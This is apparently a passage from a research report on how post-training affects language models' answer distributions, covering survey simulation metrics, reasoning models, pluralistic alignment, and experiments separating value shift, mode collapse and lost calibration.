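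A fair comparison would read both letter probabilities and written percentages from both models. Grief-Albert and colleagues came closer to this by asking base models to estimate the percentages too. They averaged several replies from each base model, because its replies varied more, but took only one from each post-trained model. Averaging alone can improve a score, since the total variation distance of an average prediction is never greater than the average distance of the separate predictions. Averaging the same number of replies from both models would remove this advantage.

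By contrast, it may matter less whether a researcher reads the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters or counts its repeated answers to the same prompt. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that the two methods gave very similar distributions on questions from the World Values Survey, although it cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities did not match the answers they wrote. Asking a model to estimate how others would answer, instead of asking for its own answer, makes a larger difference.

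The percentages a model writes can be stable yet specific to that model, so only a comparison with real people shows whether they describe a population accurately. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to assign probabilities to hundreds of airports, restaurants or products. Repeated requests to one model quickly settled on the same leading options, but different models disagreed. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models named the same most likely airport for only about 30 per cent of the traveller profiles.

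### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a letter's probability then depends on what they have written. The full answer distribution is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning).

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's chains of thought end in favour of a policy and 40 per cent end against it, and after each one the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the matching answer letter. The letter probabilities after any one chain have an entropy of 0.08 bits, but averaged over many chains they split about 60 to 40, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. A single reading would therefore make the model look nearly certain even though its answer varies between attempts. A single reading doesn't understate the spread of a base model that answers directly, so using one for both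 models makes the comparison unequal.

The remedy is to generate many chains and count the answers, but a small sample also biases the comparison against the model with the better distribution. If a model matches a 60-to-40 split exactly and a researcher samples it 16 times, the sampled shares will differ from people's by an average of 0.10 in total variation, the same distance as the evenly split model in the table. For a model at 99 to 1, sampling hardly changes the average distance, because nearly every sample falls on the same side of people's split.

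*Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, generated five chains of thought for each of 52 respondent profiles and reused each chain for all 12 promotions. Pooling across respondents gives 260 answers for each promotion, enough for a reasonably precise overall distribution, but each respondent's own distribution is estimated from only five answers.

When a model writes percentages, it can give a whole distribution after one chain of thought, so narrowness after a single chain matters less. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped little.

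| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought makes a model deliberate more rationally than most people do when they answer a survey. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently improve how well two Qwen 3 models matched subgroups of survey respondents, and sometimes made the match worse, whereas written percentages improved it. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), answers that followed a chain of thought were heavily concentrated on particular options, most of all for Llama 4. The reasoning may not have caused this concentration, because direct answers were about as accurate and diverse.

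How developers trained the reasoning may matter more than its length. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups over three tasks. Models trained on human feedback predicted how annotators would disagree better when asked to think step by step. Reasoning learned through rewards for checkable answers made the predictions worse. Such rewards teach a model to look for one correct answer, which works poorly when the task is to predict how people split. Karouzos and colleagues found that similar rewards left the RL-Zero models' replies varied, but the two findings are compatible because replies can vary without matching the way people vary.

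### Repairing the spread with survey data

If a low score reflected a permanent property of post-trained models, training them on human answers shouldn't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. All four were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models before its own training, so the study doesn't compare models before and after ordinary post-training.

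The prompts named a demographic group and asked a question from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. The researchers calculated each model's collision probability from its letter probabilities. For people, they counted how often two different respondents from the group gave the same answer. They did not pair respondents with themselves, which would have made small groups look more uniform than they are.

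| Model | Before survey training, range over three surveys | After training on the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

These are median collision ratios. Three of the four models began with about a third to two-thirds as many effective answers as people. After roughly 3,000 training examples, each one respondent's answer to one question, all the medians were within 10 per cent of 1. Training on less data sometimes moved the median further from 1. For Qwen3.5 2B on the General Social Survey, it rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling back towards 1.

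The result for Qwen3.5 2B also shows why a collision ratio needs a measure of location beside it. Before any survey training, this model's ratio was almost perfect, but the median total variation distance from people was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey. Its answers were therefore as spread out as people's but distributed differently across the options. After training on the most data, the medians fell to between 0.057 and 0.109, so the models had learned location as well as spread.

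The paper proves a bound that explains why these two improvements go together. The difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people to the model, so it shrinks to zero as the model's distribution approaches people's. But the collision probabilities can also be equal when the distributions differ, as with the model that reverses a 60-to-40 split.

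Ratios from different surveys are also hard to compare. A model's collision probability can't exceed 1, so its ratio can't exceed 1/C(*p*). That limit is 1.92 when people split 60 to 40 and 1.10 when they split 95 to 5. The three narrow models had their highest ratios on the World Values Survey. This could be because they gave narrower answers there, but also because the groups surveyed were more divided or the questions had more answer options.

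The recovery fits Suh and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on survey data nearly erased the difference between a base model and its chat version. Neither result shows what caused the narrowing. The paper's further check also used new respondents to the same surveys, so it doesn't show that the models would match people on questions new to the models.

### Whether a model should mirror a population

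All of these scores, except the pure measures of spread, treat the distribution of people's answers as the right one for the model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model that meets this standard distributionally pluralistic, and describes two other ways a model could respect disagreement. One is Overton pluralism, where a model's replies cover a range of reasonable views, as Lake and colleagues saw in Llama 2 Chat. The other is steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked.

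An assistant can do well on either of the other standards and badly on distributional pluralism. If 60 per cent of people support an immigration policy and 40 per cent oppose it, an assistant might explain both sides to every user and argue for either on request. Its replies would hardly vary, and when forced to pick a multiple-choice answer, it might pick the same one every time. A distributionally pluralistic assistant would oppose the policy in 40 per cent of conversations. A researcher simulating a survey needs that variation, but a person who asks one question would get a one-sided answer chosen at random.

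A model's narrow default answers are weak evidence of how well it can take another point of view, so steerability needs a separate test. Hu and colleagues measured something close to steerability by naming a group in the prompt. All five leading models they checked predicted specific groups less well than the general population, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. They did not report this comparison for base models.

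Distributional pluralism is also a doubtful goal on questions where a large minority is wrong or unkind. SimBench includes datasets on belief in conspiracies and on Machiavellian attitudes, where even the best models often did worse than a uniform distribution. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to simulate such views. A psychologist studying those attitudes would consider this a failure of prediction. A developer may have wanted this reluctance when the assistant gives its own opinion, but would still have reason to worry if the assistant could not estimate how many people hold the views.

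Even when matching people's answers is the right goal, someone has to decide which people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who calls a model pluralistic should name the population, country or subgroup whose judgements define success. SimBench names the population in its prompts, but many of its datasets come from website volunteers or online workers, and only eight of the 20 used representative sampling. The writers of a base model's training text were not sampled to represent any population. When a base model scores better than its assistant on questions that divide Americans, it has come closer to a population that neither model was trained to match.

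## Tests that separate an adopted value from a collapsed distribution

Two models can be equally far from a population's answers but have become narrow for different reasons. If an assistant gives "favour" a probability of 0.97 when asked about immigration, researchers need other prompts to find out whether it would also favour immigration in an essay, whether it could argue the other side on request, and whether it is just as certain when asked to pick a random number.

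### What each reading predicts

The predictions in this table are this report's own, based on the definitions of the three readings. They do not appear in this form in the studies below.

| Test | Value shift | Mode collapse | Lost calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items without value content | Need not narrow | Narrow | Narrow, most in models that are overconfident about facts |
| Reworded or reversed question | Same stance | Narrow, but the leading answer may change | Narrow, but the leading answer may change |
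| Open-ended answer | Same stance | Replies resemble one another, whatever their stance | No clear prediction |
| New topic | The trained stance carries over | Narrow, towards whatever already led | Narrow, towards whatever already led |
| Instruction to take the opposite view | Model follows it or openly declines | Fails if training fixed one output, works if it only sharpened | Works, with too much certainty |
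| Recognising the opposite view | Works | Fails if training fixed one output, works if it only sharpened | Works, with too much certainty |
| Light retraining on something else | Default stance stays | Spread returns | Spread returns, with the answers in the same order |

No single row cleanly separates value shift, mode collapse and lost calibration. Mode collapse and lost calibration predict nearly the same results in several rows, so rewording a question or changing the topic can test for value shift but can't distinguish the other two. Value shift and lost calibration both predict that the model can still recognise the opposite view.

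The entries for mode collapse depend on how the collapse happened. Pure sharpening never changes which answer is most likely, so if a model stops following an instruction it followed before, something other than sharpening has changed the model.

West and Potts's random integers already show that assistants can narrow when no value is at stake. The other tests need different experiments.

### Consistency across wordings and settings

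*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. It compares models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. Its inconsistency score is zero when the answer distributions are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. For related questions on American topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.12 before post-training and 0.19 afterwards, while people averaged 0.29.

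The score is biased towards flat distributions, which helps the base model seem the most consistent. Suppose a base model's support for a policy falls from 55 to 45 per cent when the question is reworded. Its leading answer has changed, but the two distributions differ by only 0.007 bits of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The same reversal in an assistant whose support falls from 99 to 1 per cent gives a difference of 0.92 bits. A model that always split evenly would get a perfect score without favouring either answer.

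The results for single topics are more informative. The post-trained Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. The assistant may have a settled stance on one topic and not on the other. (Some inconsistency is reasonable, as Moore and colleagues point out, because a person can object to euthanasia morally but not want it to be illegal.)

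Open-ended answers are a harder test. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long ones. *VAL-Bench* (2025) used 115,000 pairs of prompts, each pair framing a controversy from opposing sides, and found a trade-off between refusing and expressing values. Researchers have to count refusals separately because a model that refuses both prompts in a pair never contradicts itself.

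A model that keeps its stance when a question is paraphrased may still change it when the setting changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five assistants made more than 1.2 million choices between two options, some in answer to direct questions and others as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The setting affected the choices far more than paraphrasing or temperature did.

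In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people. Their choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons between two settings. In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes. The order of the categories stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

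These changes were partly systematic. Compared with its own average, every model leaned towards richer countries when asked directly and towards poorer ones in video scripts. The result doesn't rule out underlying values, since a person might also write differently for a teacher and for Reddit without changing her mind. But it means that a researcher who only paraphrases a bare question has no evidence about how the model will answer in other settings.

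*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences respond sensibly to reasons. If a model prefers A to B because of some feature of A, it should still prefer A when A has more of that feature. The researchers built 100 ladders of seven statements, each more choice-worthy than the one below it, and had models choose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative if it chose each statement at least as often as those below it.

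| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip over seven steps counts as a failure. But the results still weaken the argument that if a formula can summarise a model's choices, the model must have values. The largest model also wasn't the most coherent. Neither this comparison nor the one between settings included a base model, so they don't show whether post-training made preferences more or less coherent.

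### Training models towards one side

A more direct experiment is to train a model on one side of a disagreement and then run several of the tests on it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions at opposite ends of a cultural dimension described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The other five dimensions are acceptance of hierarchy, individualism versus collectivism, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint.

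The researchers trained one copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes 12 runs. They kept all the questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the questions from the other five domains. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model to Llama 3.1. They call the starting checkpoints "base", but GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so its results show the effect of further one-sided training, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

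After training, the researchers asked each question in three ways. The default prompt included no perspective. In the steering prompt, they described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to answer by it, even against its own preference. In the recognition prompt, they gave the same description and asked only which action fitted it. They counted a question as steerable if the model followed the instruction for both ends, and as recognised if it matched both descriptions to the right actions.

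The table shows Llama 3.1's results on test questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side Llama was trained to take or, under steering, the side requested.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
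| Recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, steered, both directions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Before fine-tuning, the default was on the trained side for 50 per cent of questions, because this figure averages runs trained towards opposite ends. After fine-tuning, it was on the trained side for 99 per cent of questions about both work and family. The default also moved most of the way to the trained side in free-text answers, although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Training moved copies of the same model to opposite ends of all six dimensions, so it did more than strengthen whichever side the model already favoured.

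This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a value shift, because the new default still tracked the content of the questions when their domain and format changed. The transfer is limited, though, because GPT-4 wrote all of the questions, so the individualist action in a question about work may be worded much like the one in a question about education. Dierking and colleagues restrict their claims to behaviour within CDEval, and they ran each configuration only once.

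With reinforcement learning, the default was on the trained side for 52 per cent of questions at a reward strength of β = 5, 69 per cent at β = 20 and 92 per cent at β = 1,000. At the weakest settings, the models mostly kept the side they had started on. The formula for the optimum predicts this when β times the reward gap is smaller than that side's starting lead.

The researchers also reversed the preferred answer on some training questions to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on at least 83 per cent of questions in every dimension. At β = 1,000, the trained default was 93 per cent, about the same as with unanimous labels. The minority had lost most of its influence before the language model began training. With 45 per cent of the labels reversed, the typical reward gap was at most 0.01,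 and the default reached only 70 per cent.

### Unable or unwilling

Steering can fail because the model can't identify the answer that fits the requested view, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and report that only a small share were "won't" failures.

In the final figures for Llama 3.1, the models recognised both sides on 11 per cent of questions but followed both instructions on only 0.9 per cent. They therefore recognised both sides without following both instructions on 10 or 11 per cent of questions and failed at both on 88 or 89 per cent, so about nine in ten failures were of the "can't" kind.

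But "can't" may be too strong. A model that guessed independently would match both descriptions on a quarter of the questions. The models scored 11 per cent, so they were probably giving the trained answer whichever question they were asked, rather than guessing. The free-text results also cast doubt on "can't". When the models were told to argue for the side they had been trained against, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side, even though by then they almost never chose that side's action from a list.

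Recognition was also not necessary for steering before the one-sided training. Llama 3.1 could be steered on 88 per cent of questions and recognised both sides on 76 per cent, so it followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where recognition failed. The two abilities became closely linked only after the training, perhaps because the same tendency overrode both kinds of prompt.

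Dierking and colleagues tested whether the lost abilities could return by training the fine-tuned Llama models only to say which action matched a description. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, mostly after a small number of updates, but the models' default answers stayed on the side favoured by the original fine-tuning for 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 35 per cent in one of the 12 runs, where the model had been fine-tuned towards short-term thinking.

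The recovery suggests that the models had retained knowledge of the other view. It doesn't prove that failed recognition caused the failed steering, because the two prompts have similar wording, and half of the new training examples required the action that the models had learned to avoid. Practice at reading the principle in the prompt may have directly improved performance on both tasks. Measurement is also a problem for seven of the 12 retrained models, which put less than 0.20 of their probability on the letters A and B. Steerability averaged 95 per cent in the other five, which put at least half there.

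A repeat with Pew questions gave a less clear result. This time, the two sides were the majority positions of opposed groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

| Political questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognised | 13% | 33% | 64% |

One-sided training reduced steerability but improved recognition. Recognition training then raised steerability well above its original level, so it taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

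### One change with two effects

A simple calculation shows how one training run can produce both a stance that transfers and a loss of steerability. Suppose a model starts evenly split, and an instruction to take one side adds 3 to that side's log-odds. Suppose one-sided training then adds a constant to the trained side's log-odds, whatever the topic or prompt.

| Added by training | Default: trained side | Told to take the opposite side: opposite side |
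|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 12% |

With an addition of 2, the model has a clear default but still follows the opposite instruction more often than not. With an addition of 5, it usually doesn't. The model is just as sensitive to the instruction, which still divides the odds by about 20, but the odds now start at about 148 to 1 in favor of the trained side, too high for the instruction to reverse.

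All the one-sided examples used a neutral prompt, so a model that favours individualism unless instructed otherwise has the same training loss as one that always favours it. The fine-tuning loss keeps falling as the trained answer's probability approaches 1, so training keeps strengthening the default even after it is dominant.

The DPO results fit this account. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every reward strength. Steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 0.5 but fell below 25 per cent at β = 20. A model can therefore acquire a strong default and still be able to take the other side, if training stops reinforcing that default soon enough.

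The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret. In free text, the models trained at β = 10 had a steerability score of 4.31, compared with 5.38 for those trained at β = 1,000. But only 69 per cent of their free-text answers were well formed, so some of the lost steerability probably came from general damage to the models rather than from a strong stance.

### Steering by example after ordinary post-training

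One-sided training is artificial, so it matters whether ordinary assistants lose steerability too. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with their developers' post-trained versions. It tested how well examples in the prompt could steer each model. For instance, a prompt might give several of one person's survey answers and ask the model to predict the next. Other tasks used numbers drawn from an unknown distribution or people's preferences between chatbots.

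Across 76 comparisons, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and significantly raised it in 7, although these counts add up to only 75. Two of the seven gains were in predicting preferences between chatbots, which is close to what assistants train on. On eight tests of general knowledge and ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2, so the models had not generally become worse at using examples. Each post-trained model also used the best of three prompt formats.

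Accuracy here depends only on the model's most probable answer, which sharpening can't change. In the 35 comparisons where accuracy fell, post-training must therefore have changed some of the most probable answers. The drops in accuracy could still be small, as they were when the models predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
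|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The calibration error compares a model's probabilities with how often people gave the predicted answers, so it is well defined even for opinion questions. All three base models were close to calibrated. Gemma and Qwen lost most of that calibration but little accuracy, which strongly supports the lost-calibration reading on this task. Llama lost more accuracy and hardly any calibration, so the reading fits some developers' post-training better than others'.

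Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or may concentrate too much on tasks with one right answer. They did not test these explanations fully, but one of their experiments supports the second. They trained some base models on about 3,900 sequences of tasks with right answers, and others on the same number of sequences from varied distributions. Given three examples and no description, the models trained on right answers averaged 21 different valid outputs in 100 attempts, while the others averaged 36. The models trained on right answers were also worse at matching human and numerical distributions. Training on tasks with right answers can therefore reduce variety without teaching a model any stance.

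### Training that keeps other answers available

Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called spectrum tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers or draws from one distribution. The model is trained to predict only the outputs, in a single pass through the data. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting those probabilities to the examples it has already seen.

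The table shows averages over the three families. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the match to target distributions, so lower is better. The last column counts distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts from a description alone.

| Model | Distance from target distributions | Different valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Developer's post-trained version | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Base after spectrum tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |
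| Post-trained version after spectrum tuning | 0.069 | 33.4 |

On tasks from sources outside the training data, spectrum tuning matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, improved it in 3 and lowered it in 2. The last row also tests recovery. After the same training, the developers' assistants matched the target distributions as well as the base models did, much as Suh and colleagues' chat model recovered after fine-tuning on survey data. The drawback is that spectrum-tuned models usually do worse than ordinary assistants on general tests, where they perform about as well as base models.

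Dierking and colleagues propose a different remedy, which lets a developer set how often each view should appear by default. Training maximises the reward as usual but adds a penalty when the model's mix of stances departs from the target. For two views, the optimum is

*p*(view) ∝ *p*ʀ(view)^(1 − α) × *q*(view)^α,

where *p*ʀ is the result of reward training alone, *q* is the target and α grows with the strength of the penalty. If reward training alone would give one view 98 per cent and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 gives it 87.5 per cent.

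In a preliminary test, the method moved one dimension towards its target while the reward still pushed another to one side. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. However, the target was a mix of stances over all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by giving one fixed answer to each question, as long as different questions got different sides. The test did not measure whether the method preserves steerability.

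### What a pass or a failure allows us to say

All of these tests need a result from the starting model for comparison. In the Pew experiment, the recognition score rose from 13 per cent to 33 per cent after one-sided training, but without the first figure, the second might look like a loss. A base model may also already favour the stance that its assistant expresses, in which case the assistant's consistency is not evidence that post-training taught that stance.

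A stance doesn't count as a value if it changes with the wording or the order of the options. If it changes only between settings, such as a news article and a Reddit post, the narrower claim that the model has a stance in each setting may still hold. We can call the change a value shift if the stance differs from the starting model's, holds in free text and appears on topics outside training, but this doesn't show that the model holds the view as a person would.

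A model that takes the opposite side when asked can still express that view, even though its default is narrow. A model that fails this test on multiple-choice questions may still be able to argue for that side in free text, so researchers should test both formats before concluding that it can't represent the view. They should also report how far the instruction moved the log-odds. No movement would mean that the model didn't respond to the instruction, while a large shift that left the answer unchanged would mean that the default was too strong for the instruction to overcome.

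Quick recovery after retraining suggests that post-training suppressed the ability rather than erased it, but only if the retraining didn't teach it afresh. Giving the starting model the same retraining would help check this. If the starting model's steerability rose by a similar amount, the recovery would be little evidence of what post-training had left intact.
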